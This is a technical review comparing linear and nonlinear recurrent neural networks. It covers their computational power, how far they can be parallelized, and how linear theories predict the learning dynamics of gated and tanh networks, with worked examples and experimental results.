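The graph consists of numbered nodes joined by arrows, called edges. Each node has at most one outgoing edge, which leads to a node with a higher number. The network reads a starting node, then the edges, sorted by the number of the node they leave, and then a target node. It must report whether the path from the start reaches the target.

Suppose the start is node 1 and the edges are 1→3, 2→4 and 3→5. The network moves from 1 to 3, ignores the edge 2→4 because it is not at node 2, and then moves from 3 to 5. Node 5 is reachable and node 4 is not. If s is the current node and the next edge is i→j, the rule is

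s becomes j if s = i, and otherwise stays the same.

A linear recurrence can follow this rule with one unit per node, holding a 1 at the current node and 0 elsewhere. For the edge 2→4, the matrix adds entry 2 to entry 4 and clears entry 2, which changes nothing unless the path is at node 2. But this takes as many units as there are nodes, and a network of fixed size must handle graphs of every size. If a single unit holds the number s instead, the update has to test whether s equals i. That test isn't linear in s, and a matrix computed from the edge alone can't depend on its result.

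For a single linear layer, Merrill and colleagues prove the limit without relying on any conjecture. When the input has no edges, the correct answer is yes only if the start and target are the same node. A table of correct answers, with a row for each start and a column for each target, therefore has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so its rank equals the number of nodes. If a linear layer has N state numbers and a linear readout, its table of outputs has rank at most N + 1, so it can't output exactly 1 for yes and 0 for no when there are more than N + 1 nodes.

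This proof doesn't cover networks whose answer is yes whenever their output is positive. For example, ½ − (s − t)² is positive only when the start s equals the target t, and a linear layer can compute it with a few state numbers. Adding edges rules out these networks too. If any chosen set of nodes is given edges to the target, the correct answer is yes for exactly those nodes. With one state number, three possible starts give three values on a line, and no threshold can separate the middle value from the other two. In general, any N + 2 points in N dimensions can be split into two groups that no threshold on a weighted sum separates (Radon's theorem). A single linear layer with this kind of readout therefore needs about one state number per node, whatever its precision.

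A nonlinear recurrence needs only two counters, S and I, to follow edges from a starting node. Each node appears in the input as a run of identical symbols, three for node 3, and S starts at the starting node's number. For each symbol of an edge's first node, the network subtracts 1 from S and adds 1 to I. If S is 0 after the last of these symbols, the edge leaves the current node, and the network adds 1 to S for each symbol of the edge's second node. If S isn't 0, the network adds 1 to S and subtracts 1 from I until I is 0, which restores the old value of S.

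With the edges above, S goes from 1 to 0 and up to 3, from 3 to 1 and back to 3, and then from 3 to 0 and up to 5. The only nonlinear part is the test for zero. Units that replace negative values with zero (ReLU units) can perform it on whole numbers, because

ReLU(S + 1) − 2 ReLU(S) + ReLU(S − 1)

is 1 when S is 0 and 0 for every other whole number. Merrill and colleagues reset I in a single step in one of the two cases. A fixed network of ReLU units can't do that for arbitrarily large counts, but counting down works just as well.

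Their update contains a small feedforward network, which is more than an ordinary tanh layer or GRU has. Tanh layers and GRUs also keep their states between −1 and 1, so they would have to store large counts as ever finer fractions. Although the theorem shows what nonlinear recurrence can compute, it therefore doesn't guarantee that every standard nonlinear cell can compute the same things.

### Why linear recurrences need so few rounds

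A linear recurrent network with several layers and nonlinear functions between them could in principle exceed the one-layer limit. Merrill and colleagues therefore bound what the whole network can compute, using the complexity class PNC1.

This class uses circuits whose gates add, subtract or multiply two whole numbers of any length. The number of rounds of gates may grow only as the logarithm of the input's length, and the answer is yes if the final number is positive. A linear recurrence fits this class because a circuit can multiply the recurrence's matrices in pairs, as the parallel scan does. The matrices have a fixed size, so multiplying two of them takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications. The circuit can handle fractions by storing a/b as the pair (a, b).

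Real hardware works with bits, and multiplying long numbers takes more than one round of simple gates. For an input of length n, the best known conversion to such gates needs on the order of log n × log* n rounds, where log* n is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm to bring n down to 1 or less. Transformers need on the order of log n rounds. Since log* n is 5 when n is a million and stays at 5 until n exceeds 2^65536, linear recurrences are almost as parallel as transformers.

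The proof is less convincing for networks with several layers. A nonlinear function between two layers has to test or read the digits of the numbers it receives from the lower layer, whereas a PNC1 circuit tests a number only once, at the end. Merrill and colleagues assume that such circuits can be chained, which isn't obvious. The bound on the number of rounds still holds, because ordinary gates can compute all the digits after each layer, and a fixed number of layers multiplies the number of rounds by only a constant. That bound is enough for the comparison with nonlinear networks.

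### Precision sets the size of the gap

What a nonlinear recurrence can compute depends on how many bits its numbers have. If the bit count grows as log n, where n is the input length, the state is a fixed number of counters, each able to count up to some power of n. The class **L** contains the problems a computer can solve with that much working memory, so the network can't solve anything outside **L**.

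Following a path is as hard as any problem in L. A computer with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many possible memory states, and each one leads to exactly one next state. Its run is therefore a path through a graph in which every node has one outgoing edge. The edges of this graph may lead backwards, but copying the graph fixes that. Suppose the path is 1→3→2→4. Reading the edges once, in order of the node they leave, gives 1→3, 2→4, 3→2, and the network ends at node 2 because the edge 2→4 came too early. If every edge leads into the next copy of the graph instead, all edges lead forwards, and the network moves from 1 to 3 in the second copy, to 2 in the third and to 4 in the fourth.

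If a linear recurrence could follow paths in graphs of every size, every problem in L would have circuits of depth about log n × log* n. The best known circuits for such problems have depth on the order of log² n.

With a bit count that grows polynomially in n, a nonlinear recurrence can do much more. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s how to keep a stack of bits in a single number. A stack allows a program to add a bit on top (push) or remove the top bit (pop). Write the stack as a base-4 fraction in which the digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. Then

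push b: s becomes s/4 + (2b + 1)/4

pop: s becomes 4s − (2b + 1), where b is the top bit.

Pushing 1 onto an empty stack gives 0.75, and pushing 0 on top of that gives 0.4375. The top bit is 1 if s is at least 0.75 and 0 if s is between 0.25 and 0.5. The gap between these ranges lets a continuous function read the bit. Merrill and colleagues use base 2 instead, which leaves no gap. Stacks of five bits with different top bits can have values as close as 0.97 and 1.03, and longer stacks come even closer. Their proof needs base 4 or a similar encoding to work with a fixed ReLU network.

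A linear recurrence can push, because the new value is linear in the state s, but it can't pop, because the amount to subtract depends on a digit of s.

Two stacks can hold the parts of a Turing machine's tape to the left and right of its current position, so one nonlinear layer with enough precision can run any program, which makes the network Turing-complete. The network takes only one step per input symbol, so Merrill and colleagues give it more time by adding blank symbols to the end of the input. With polynomially many blanks, it can solve a problem as hard as any in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Practical networks have far less precision than this requires, since each stored bit takes two binary digits and a double-precision number has room for only about 26 stored bits.

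At fixed precision, linear and nonlinear networks are both finite automata, so neither can follow paths in graphs of every size. They still differ in how much state they need. A nonlinear network can store its position among 300 nodes in nine bits, while a single linear layer with a threshold readout needs about 300 numbers in its state. For a million nodes, the nonlinear network needs 20 bits and the linear layer needs about a million numbers.

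| Bits per number | Linear recurrence | Nonlinear recurrence | What would have to be true for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | finite automaton | finite automaton | nothing unproved, but the gap is only in size |
| Grows as log n | about log n × log* n rounds | can solve the hardest problems in L | some problem in L needs more rounds than that |
| Polynomial in n | about log n × log* n rounds | can solve the hardest problems in P | some problem in P needs more rounds than that |

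### Sums over many routes

Linear recurrences also differ from one another in what they can compute. Merrill and colleagues separate them with another task, in which the network reads a sequence of 3-by-3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and outputs whether the top-left entry of their product is positive. This task is as hard as any problem in PNC1.

Each entry in a product of n 3×3 matrices is a sum over 3^(n−1) routes through the matrices. In a permutation-diagonal network, each column of the recurrent matrix has at most one nonzero entry, so at most one route contributes to each column of the product. Circuits can find that route by tracking a finite state and then multiply the numbers along it, so these networks stay within NC1. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so each route stays at the unit where it began.

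DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can add routes together. One step of RWKV-7 can replace a single state entry with any weighted sum of the others. Each 3-by-3 matrix arrives as nine tokens, and nine such steps are enough to multiply the running product by it. DeltaNet's matrices are symmetric, so it needs three steps merely to add one entry to another:

[−1, −2; −2, −1] × [½, 0; 0, 1] × [⅔, −⅔; −⅔, −⅓] = [1, 1; 0, 1]

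The matrix on the far left has an eigenvalue of −3, but DeltaNet models keep their eigenvalues between −1 and 1, or in a narrower range, for stability. In exact arithmetic, scaling the matrix down solves this problem. Scaling by a positive factor doesn't change the sign of any entry, and every matrix that doesn't lengthen any vector is a product of DeltaNet steps with eigenvalues between −1 and 1.

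Both constructions use four layers. Three of them look up the next step in a table indexed by recent tokens, and the fourth carries it out. For RWKV-7, the index covers 18 tokens, each with three possible values, so the table has about 7 billion entries. For DeltaNet, it covers 1,404 tokens, and the table has more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries. The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but a trained network would have to find a more efficient method.

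### What trained networks learned

Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer networks on graphs of up to 100 nodes and on sequences of up to 100 matrices, then tested them on sizes up to 300. They compared a nonlinear recurrent network with DeltaNet, RWKV-7, Mamba and a transformer.

On the graph task, every network did well up to size 100. Beyond that, the nonlinear network stayed almost perfect while all the others got substantially worse. The theory predicts this pattern, but the graphs were much easier than the theorem requires. According to the paper's appendix, each graph was two separate paths that together covered all the nodes, and the networks had to decide whether the first and last nodes were on the same path.

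Suppose one path is 0→2→3→5 and the other is 1→4. Consecutive nodes are on the same path only if an edge joins them, and the only such edge here is 2→3. We therefore change paths four times as we count from node 0 to node 5. Four is even, so nodes 0 and 5 are on the same path. The network can solve every graph of this type by computing the parity of the number of changes, without comparing its state with an input. It only has to check whether the two ends of an edge are consecutive numbers, and both ends come from the input.

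A linear recurrence with negative eigenvalues can compute parity at any length. The linear networks' failures on larger graphs therefore don't test the theorem. They may have the same cause as the parity failures that Grazzi and colleagues found, but the listed training settings omit DeltaNet's eigenvalue range, which would help to determine whether they do. A fairer test of the theorem would use graphs in which many paths run side by side and merge.

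The matrix experiments had two versions. In one, the network had to output an entry of the running product modulo a fixed prime. The nonlinear network, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 were almost perfect up to length 100 and got moderately worse on longer sequences, while Mamba and the transformer did poorly at every length. A fixed prime allows only finitely many products, so this version is ordinary state tracking. The result supports the division between Mamba and the networks that mix units, but it doesn't show that any network computed anything outside NC1.

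The other version had no modulus, and the network had to decide whether the top-left entry of the product was zero. The same three networks were perfect or almost perfect up to length 300. This is surprising because the entries typically grow to around 40 digits, far more than one floating-point number can hold exactly. The networks probably relied on some simpler regularity in the data.

Merrill and colleagues didn't train a permutation-diagonal network, so the predicted difference between that design and DeltaNet remains untested.

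### The conjectures after the autumn of 2026

For networks with several layers, the gap between linear and nonlinear recurrence depends on an unproved statement at each level of precision. At logarithmic precision, the gap requires some problem in L to need more than about log n × log* n rounds. At polynomial precision, it is enough that some problem in P needs more rounds than any fixed power of log n (NC ≠ P).

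AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in late 2026, including some about nearby classes. OpenAI proved that access to random numbers doesn't enlarge L (discussed in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean*, 2026). Hoza (2026) showed in *NL = UL* that two kinds of nondeterministic computation with logarithmic memory are equally powerful. Both results compare machines with the same small memory and don't determine how many parallel rounds it takes to simulate such a machine.

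The result closest in subject is a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits of additions and multiplications like those that define PNC1. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day in November. The theorem shows that no such circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. But circuits that work on bits may be much stronger than circuits restricted to arithmetic. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that the theorem therefore doesn't separate the traditional complexity classes, which include L and P. P versus NP was still open in early December, as Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't settle whether NC ≠ P.

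A proof might start from the KRW conjecture, which is roughly that computing one function of the results of another requires the sum of their separate depths. Cook and Mertz (2024), in *Tree Evaluation is in Space O(log n log log n)*, show that if this conjecture is true, some problem in L is outside NC1. That would separate nonlinear recurrences from permutation-diagonal ones. It wouldn't quite be enough to separate them from DeltaNet and RWKV-7, which may be able to solve problems slightly beyond NC1.

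Most theorists would still be very surprised if either statement failed. But theorists also widely believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, until OpenAI refuted it in October (Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the details). The limit for a single linear layer is more certain, since it doesn't depend on any conjecture.

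### The price in parallel time

Even a nonlinear recurrence can be partly parallelized at logarithmic precision. Its state has only polynomially many possible values, so each step can be written as a table that lists the new state for every old one. These tables can be merged in pairs, just as matrices are in the parallel scan. Merging them all takes about log n rounds, and each lookup in such a large table takes about log n layers of simple gates, so the whole computation takes about log² n layers. For a million tokens, log n is about 20 and log² n is about 400.

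The tables are far too large to build, since a state of 256 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^4096 possible values. Practical approaches instead use Newton's method, which replaces the nonlinear recurrence with a series of linear ones. *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length* (2023) introduced a version called DEER. Each iteration is a scan of about log n rounds that multiplies full Jacobian matrices, so the work grows with the cube of the state size.

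Quasi-DEER, a variant of DEER, keeps only the diagonal of each Jacobian. It usually needs more repetitions, but each one is faster and takes less memory. In *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), both methods ran a GRU up to twenty times as fast as step-by-step evaluation, and quasi-DEER used as little as a tenth of DEER's memory.

*Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) proves that DEER always converges in exact arithmetic. The starting state is known and each repetition gets at least one more state right, so DEER needs at most one repetition per time step. Merrill and colleagues cite a faster result for predictable networks, in which small disturbances die out, with a total time on the order of log² n. Their theory suggests the same order for nonlinear recurrences in general.

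Path-following is a bad case for Newton's method. Take the edges 1→3, 2→4 and 3→5 again, and suppose the test for s = i is a narrow spike that is flat away from zero. If the initial guess is that the path stays at node 1, the first repetition finds the move to node 3 and carries that position forward to the end. The second repetition finds the move from 3 to 5, which the first missed because the initial guess was never at node 3. Each repetition finds one more move, so a path with 100 moves takes 100 repetitions.

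An individual nonlinear network may be easy to parallelize. Danieli and colleagues needed only three repetitions for their language models. Merrill and colleagues write in a summary for general readers that the greater power of nonlinear networks "will always come with a parallelism cost", which is true of the class as a whole if the conjectures hold, but not necessarily of each network.

Each repetition of Newton's method is itself an input-dependent linear recurrence, with matrices computed from the previous repetition's output. If three repetitions are enough for every input, then three stacked linear layers with suitable nonlinear functions between them can compute the same thing as the nonlinear recurrence. For a nonlinear recurrence to compute something that no linear network of fixed depth can, the number of repetitions must therefore keep growing with the length of the input.

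## Do linear networks predict how nonlinear ones learn to remember?

A network capable of holding a memory must still learn the weights to do so. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Linear theories correctly predict several features of this process in nonlinear networks, including the difficulty of learning from inputs far in the past. The most detailed theories, which describe learning from start to finish, have been compared only with simulations of linear networks.

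### Gradients that vanish or explode

The output of a linear recurrence is linear in its inputs but not in its recurrent weights. In the unit h_t = a h_{t−1} + x_t, an input from ten steps ago has weight a^10 in the current state. The slope of a^10 with respect to a is 0.02 at a = 0.5, 3.9 at a = 0.9 and 24 at a = 1.1. A change to a that hardly affects the memory at a = 0.5 can therefore be far too large at a = 1.1.

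In a larger network, each step back through time multiplies the learning signal by a transposed Jacobian. If g_t is the gradient of an error at time t with respect to the state at that time, then

g_{t−k} = J_{t−k+1}ᵀ … J_{t−1}ᵀ J_tᵀ g_t

In a time-invariant linear recurrence every Jacobian is A, and the product is the k-th power of Aᵀ. Along an eigenvector, the gradient changes by these factors:

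| Eigenvalue | 10 steps back | 50 steps back | 100 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 | 13,781 |

With an eigenvalue of 0.9, training responds almost entirely to recent inputs, while with 1.1, distant inputs dominate the gradient and one update can ruin the network. Sepp Hochreiter described these problems, vanishing and exploding gradients, in his 1991 diploma thesis.

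In a tanh network, each Jacobian is A with its rows multiplied by the slopes of tanh, which lie between 0 and 1. If A shrinks every vector to at most 0.9 of its length, the gradient vanishes at least as fast as 0.9^k, which is the same bound as in a linear network.

The prediction of explosion is less reliable. A linear unit with a = 1.5 has an exploding gradient, but a tanh unit with the same weight settles at 0.86 or −0.86, where each step back multiplies the gradient by 0.39. After ten steps, less than a ten-thousandth of the gradient is left. The unit holds its bit indefinitely, yet the gradient carries almost no information about the input that set it. This can't happen in a linear unit, because the memory and the gradient fade at the same rate.

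### Sensitive weights

Preventing explosions doesn't make long memories easy to learn. Because a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, the effects of a small change to one of them build up for as long as the network remembers. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, calculate this for the unit h_{t+1} = λ h_t + x_{t+1}. The sensitivity of its state to the weight, s_t = dh_t/dλ, follows

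s_{t+1} = λ s_t + h_t

so it is a fading sum of past states, which are themselves fading sums of past inputs. For independent inputs of variance 1, its mean square is (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³.

| λ | Mean squared state | Mean squared sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 264 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 251,000 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 250 million |

Making the memory ten times as long raises the squared sensitivity about a thousandfold, even though λ stays below 1 and gradients do not explode as they propagate back through time. Correlated inputs raise it further, to 100 million at λ = 0.99 if the input is always 1. Zucchet and Orvieto call this effect the curse of memory, after the theorem of the same name about which targets a network can stably approximate.

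The Linear Recurrent Unit largely avoids the problem by scaling its inputs and writing λ as an exponential. If we treat the scaling as a constant when differentiating, the mean squared sensitivity to the trained weight ν is 0.45 at λ = 0.9 and 0.50 at λ = 0.999. These measures only partly solve the problem when inputs are correlated. They also don't stop the state from becoming very sensitive to the angle of a complex eigenvalue as the eigenvalue's magnitude approaches 1. Zucchet and Orvieto tried redefining the angle to prevent this, but training became harder.

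They also trained networks of 64 units to imitate random linear networks of ten units. When the target had a long memory, the Linear Recurrent Unit did far better than a dense linear network with about ten times as many parameters. Most of the gain came from dividing the dense matrix into two-by-two blocks. The blocks leave the overall sensitivity about as high but concentrate it in a few weights. Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, can then take small steps for those weights and larger steps for the rest.

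Do the formulas also apply to gated networks? Zucchet and Orvieto tested this on networks with random initial weights, before any training. They fed Wikipedia text to networks with four recurrent layers and found that the GRU's gradients stayed about the same size however long its initial memory was. Preliminary experiments with LSTMs showed the same trend. They then took a simplified gated unit,

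h_{t+1} = f_{t+1} h_t + (1 − f_{t+1}) x_{t+1}

whose gate f depends on both the input and the state. Formulas that treat f as a constant predicted the size of the state and its sensitivity very closely.

That is encouraging, but this unit lacks the GRU's tanh, and the gates of an untrained network hardly respond to the state. When the connections from the state to the gates of a GRU were three times as strong as usual, the linear predictions began to fail, and with stronger connections the product of Jacobians exploded. Training can strengthen these connections, so a network that matches the linear predictions at the start may not match them later.

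### Two earlier predictions

A theory from 2021 predicted that linear networks are biased towards short memories. Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, proved that training a very wide linear recurrence is equivalent to training the weight on each past input directly, but with a separate learning rate for each delay. With the initial weights they used in their experiments, the rate for an input from j steps ago is proportional to

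j × 0.3^(j−1) + 2 × 0.3^j

which is 2 for the present input, 0.78 for the input from two steps ago and 0.0002 for the input from ten steps ago. The last of these learns almost 10,000 times as slowly as the first. In general, the number of training steps has to grow exponentially with the delay.

In simulations, the error of a linear recurrence with 1,000 units rose with the target's delay, while a model with equal learning rates did about equally well at every delay. This bias toward short delays can be useful when data are scarce. On recordings from a macaque's brain during a reaching task, the linear recurrence did slightly better than the equal-rate model with 4.5 minutes of data and slightly worse with 51 minutes.

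Emami and colleagues did not train any nonlinear recurrent networks. They build on a general theory of very wide networks that covers nonlinear recurrences, but they derive the geometric decay only for linear ones. Their prediction fits the slow training that Wang and colleagues saw in tanh networks with a power-law target, but the cause may be different. The proof also assumes a network so wide that its weights barely move from their initial values, but a network that changes its eigenvalues during training can acquire a longer memory.

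The other prediction, that training changes the recurrent weights in only a few directions, has better support from nonlinear networks. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Friedrich Schuessler and colleagues trained tanh networks of 256 units on three tasks from neuroscience. In one, the network had to remember the sign of the latest pulse in each of two channels. They split the total change in the recurrent matrix into rank-one patterns and kept only the strongest. Two to ten patterns recovered almost all of the improvement, although training could have changed all 65,536 recurrent weights independently.

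They found the same in a two-layer LSTM that classified film reviews. Adding ten patterns of change to the random initial weights gave full accuracy. When they simplified the whole matrices instead, including the random part, they needed more than half of the 256 possible patterns to come close to that accuracy.

Analyzing a linear network shows where the low rank comes from. Suppose the network receives a constant input through weights m and is trained to produce a target output through readout weights w. If the recurrent weights start at zero, the first gradient step is proportional to w mᵀ, a rank-one matrix that connects the units receiving the input to the units the readout uses. Early in training, this pattern grows in proportion to training time, while the next pattern grows with the cube of training time and is much smaller. Training usually finishes before the second pattern matters.

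The same model predicts that random initial recurrent weights speed up learning by a factor of about 1/(1 − g²)², where g is their strength. At g = 0.6 this is 2.4. The tanh networks also learned faster as g increased, but learning slowed again once they became chaotic, which the linear model can't reproduce. Schuessler and colleagues add that nonlinear units may create new directions for learning, and that some plateaus in the tanh networks' training may come from new fixed points appearing. So the low rank also holds in nonlinear networks, but the linear explanation for it may be incomplete.

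### Learning to integrate

Bordelon and colleagues track learning from start to finish in a linear network trained on one simple task. The input is white noise, independent from moment to moment, and the network must learn to keep a running total of it that decays at rate c*, so the target response to a brief pulse is e^(−c*t). Without recurrent connections, each unit's activity decays at rate 1. An eigenvalue μ of the recurrent matrix changes this rate to 1 − μ, so the network needs an eigenvalue of 1 − c*. At first, all the eigenvalues lie in a disc around zero, called the bulk, whose radius σ is the scale of the initial weights.

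If σ is small, learning has two phases. In the first, the input and readout weights grow in the direction of each other. Their sum grows exponentially and their difference shrinks, so they soon point the same way. Meanwhile, the recurrent matrix gains a rank-one pattern along this shared direction, and one of its eigenvalues leaves the bulk. The time this takes grows only as the logarithm of 1/σ.

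From then on the network behaves like a single unit with response u² e^(−ct), where u is the common size of the input and readout weights and c is the rate at which the unit forgets. Its error is

L = u⁴/(2c) − 2u²/(c + c*) + 1/(2c*)

Gradient descent on just u and c closely matches the training of a linear network with 250 units and ends at u = 1 and c = c*.

The formula explains why the error stays high for a long time and then drops suddenly. If u is fixed at 1 and c* approaches 0, so that the target is a perfect integrator, c changes at the rate −3/(2c²). It therefore changes faster as the unit's memory gets longer. If c starts at 1, falling to 0.5 takes seven-eighths of the training time, and falling from there to 0 takes the last eighth. The cause is the same growing sensitivity that Zucchet and Orvieto describe, though here it speeds up learning.

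This seems to conflict with the exponentially slow learning that Emami and colleagues predict, but the two theories use different targets and starting points. An integrator gives its largest weights to recent inputs, so even a network with a short memory receives a useful gradient, and a slightly longer memory immediately reduces the error. Neither is true when the target is a pure delay. Training also moves an eigenvalue in the network of Bordelon and colleagues, but not in very wide networks with the scaling of Emami and colleagues.

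With larger initial weights, the eigenvalue may not have to move at all. If

1 − σ < c* < 1 + σ

the bulk already contains the required eigenvalue, and a very wide network can combine the decay rates it has while its recurrent weights hardly change. This is called lazy learning. At σ = 0.5, a network can learn a target with c* = 0.6 in this way, but for c* = 0.2 it has to create a slower mode. A long chain of units could also approximate the target, so the task itself doesn't force the network to use one slow mode. That solution results from gradient descent and small random initial weights.

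The theory becomes harder for other targets. For a damped oscillation and very small initial weights, two eigenvalues leave the bulk one after the other along the negative real axis, collide and become a complex pair. The reduced equations match the later movements only if the pair starts outside the bulk. For a target with three decay rates, the eigenvalues collide and separate repeatedly, and Bordelon and colleagues have no exact description of this process.

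They leave tests on nonlinear networks to future work. The first phase will probably carry over to tanh networks, because small weights produce small states and the small-signal argument then applies. The end of training is less likely to carry over, because the network needs an eigenvalue close to 1 as c approaches 0, which lets small errors from tanh accumulate for longest. The sudden final drop may therefore look different in a tanh network, especially if its inputs are large.

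In *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025) study tasks in which the relation between input and output varies over the sequence. They find that a linear network learns a relation faster when the relation is stronger or occurs later in the sequence. The product of Jacobians suggests that timing matters because the effect of an early input is multiplied by the recurrent matrix many times before it reaches the output. While that matrix is small, the input therefore contributes little to the gradient. A tanh network with small weights should learn later relations faster for the same reason, but a network whose gates are initially set to retain old content might not.

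### Learning with internal noise

In the model of Bordelon and colleagues, the random initial weights determine the direction along which the network learns. Vastola and Rajan show that noise inside the network can determine it instead. In their model, the noise can be stronger in some directions of the state space than in others, and early in training the weights grow more slowly in the noisier directions. For c* = 1 and units that forget at rate 1, the growth rate is 0.48 where the noise variance is 0.1 and 0.31 where it is 1. If the weights start equal and small enough, after 20 units of training time those in the less noisy direction are more than twenty times as large as those in the noisier one.

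Noise also upsets the balance between input and readout weights, which otherwise stay equal if they start equal. The network can reduce its error by increasing the input weights and decreasing the readout weights, which leaves the signal unchanged but shrinks the noise. If nothing limits the weights, the input weights grow without bound and the readout weights approach zero.

A tanh network can only partly match linear networks here, because the linear theory relies on the freedom to use large input weights, which would saturate tanh units.

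A penalty on large weights also removes this option, and the best solution may then be for the linear network to output nothing. With c* = 1 and a penalty of strength 0.2, this happens when the noise variance exceeds about 2.15. Without the penalty there is no such threshold.

If the input and readout weights are both fixed at 1 and only the recurrent weights can change, the network gives up in a different way. The best rate of forgetting is

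c = c* √(1 + σ²) / (2 − √(1 + σ²))

where σ² is now the noise variance. At a variance of 1, the best network forgets 2.4 times as fast as the target. As the variance approaches 3, the best rate grows without limit, so the network keeps no memory.

Vastola and Rajan do not test any of this on nonlinear networks, and they list linearity as a limitation of their work. The finite range of a tanh unit might act like the penalty, so a similar collapse could occur without an explicit penalty. But saturation can also correct errors, as in Toyoizumi's chain, so the linear threshold could be too pessimistic for a network that learns to use saturation this way.

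### Learning equations for nonlinear networks

Some theories include the nonlinearity from the start. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) studies networks whose recurrent matrix has low rank. In the simplest linear case, where the matrix has rank one, four numbers determine how the network responds to every input, but predicting how it learns requires ten. The six extra numbers include the lengths of the weight vectors. Two networks can therefore behave identically and still learn differently. In one example, two such networks were trained on the same new task, and only one went through a plateau.

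Ger and Barak's equations are exact for linear networks. For nonlinear ones, they become exact as the number of units grows, if the weights follow a Gaussian distribution. The two kinds of network can therefore be compared directly, and they differ. When Ger and Barak trained a linear network on task A, then task B, then A again, all ten numbers returned to their earlier values, so they kept no trace of task B.

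A network with output z m x, whose two weights start at z = 2 and m = 1, shows why. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps z² − m² constant, here at 3. Training the product zm up to 6 gives z = 2.77 and m = 2.16, and training it back down to 2 restores exactly 2 and 1. The linear recurrent network has a similar conserved matrix. Nonlinear units can break the conservation law, so nonlinear networks more readily retain traces of past training in weights that don't affect their present behavior. Noise in the training targets can leave such traces even in a linear network.

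*Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies mean-field theory to a random nonlinear network that learns slowly from feedback. Learning can make the network's chaotic activity stable. A linear theory can't describe the initial chaos, because a linear network has no bounded chaos.

### Slow modes made by gates

A linear network with fixed weights lengthens its memory by moving an eigenvalue towards 1. A gated network has another option. Let k_t be the fraction of the old state that a GRU's update gate keeps, so that the candidate h̃_t has weight 1 − k_t. For a single unit, the sensitivity of the new state to the old one is

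J = k + (1 − k) h̃′ + (h_{t−1} − h̃_t) k′

where h̃′ and k′ are the slopes of the candidate and the gate with respect to the old state. At a resting state the old state equals the candidate, so the last term disappears. If h̃′ = 0.5 and the gate keeps 99 per cent, J is 0.995 and a disturbance takes 138 steps to halve. If the gate keeps 10 per cent, J is 0.55 and the disturbance halves in little more than one step. The resting state is the same in both cases.

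*Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab, 2020) extends this to large networks with random weights. It uses mean-field theory to find the typical activity and random matrix theory to find the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. When the GRU's update gates or the LSTM's forget gates keep most of the old state, many eigenvalues gather near 1, so the network has many slow modes. The GRU's reset gate affects how large the eigenvalues can become and how many fixed points the network has.

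A fixed linear model can match a gated network's eigenvalues at any one state, but those eigenvalues change with the state. Suppose the candidate state is 0 and the gate keeps a fraction σ(20h − 10) of the old state h, where σ is the sigmoid function. A state of 1 is still 0.995 after 100 steps, while a state of 0.2 falls to 0.0005 in one step. A linear unit would keep the same fraction of both states, and an input-dependent linear recurrence could treat them differently only if the inputs differed.

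The linear theory does explain one advantage of gates in training. To keep 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent of the old state at each step, a sigmoid gate needs biases of about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Each increase of roughly 2.3 in the bias therefore makes the memory about ten times as long, so training can lengthen the memory without ever smaller adjustments. The Linear Recurrent Unit has much the same property. But a gate also has weights on the state, and training can adjust these so that the gate keeps some contents and not others. Can and colleagues include these weights in their theory, though for random networks without a changing input. Their comparison with training on a sequence task is only preliminary, so it is unclear how closely a trained network's slow modes resemble those it had before training.

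## How much nonlinearity do trained networks need on real tasks?

The proven limits of linear recurrences mostly concern artificial tasks and inputs of arbitrary length. Processing a film review or a page of text may never require the computations they rule out. One way to find out is to train networks that differ only in how many units are nonlinear, as Brenner and Koppe did with their almost-linear networks.

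### Adding nonlinear units one at a time

Their network has M units, of which the last P are nonlinear. Its state z_t follows

z_t = A z_{t−1} + W Φ(z_{t−1}) + C s_t + b

where s_t is the input and b is a constant. The function Φ leaves the linear units alone and replaces negative values of the nonlinear units with zero. The matrix A is diagonal and only gives each nonlinear unit an extra linear connection to itself. At P = 0 the whole update is linear, and at P = M every unit is nonlinear.

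A nonlinear unit with a negative value sends nothing through W. In each of the 2^P regions, the network therefore acts like a linear network whose W has zeros in the columns of the units that are off. Trained networks use few of these regions. One network with ten nonlinear units, trained to copy symbols, stayed mostly within a small subset of its 1,024 regions while reproducing the symbols.

### Sentiment, images and speech

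For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the recurrence needed no nonlinear units. Raising P from 0 to 100 made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.20). The activity had one slow mode, with an eigenvalue near 1, and 98 per cent of the variance lay along it. The network in effect kept a running total of sentiment. Words like "worst" and "terrible" changed the total a lot, while most other words hardly changed it.

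But each word first passed through a table of pretrained word vectors and a small nonlinear network. So the result shows that a network can combine the words linearly over time, not that the whole task is linear.

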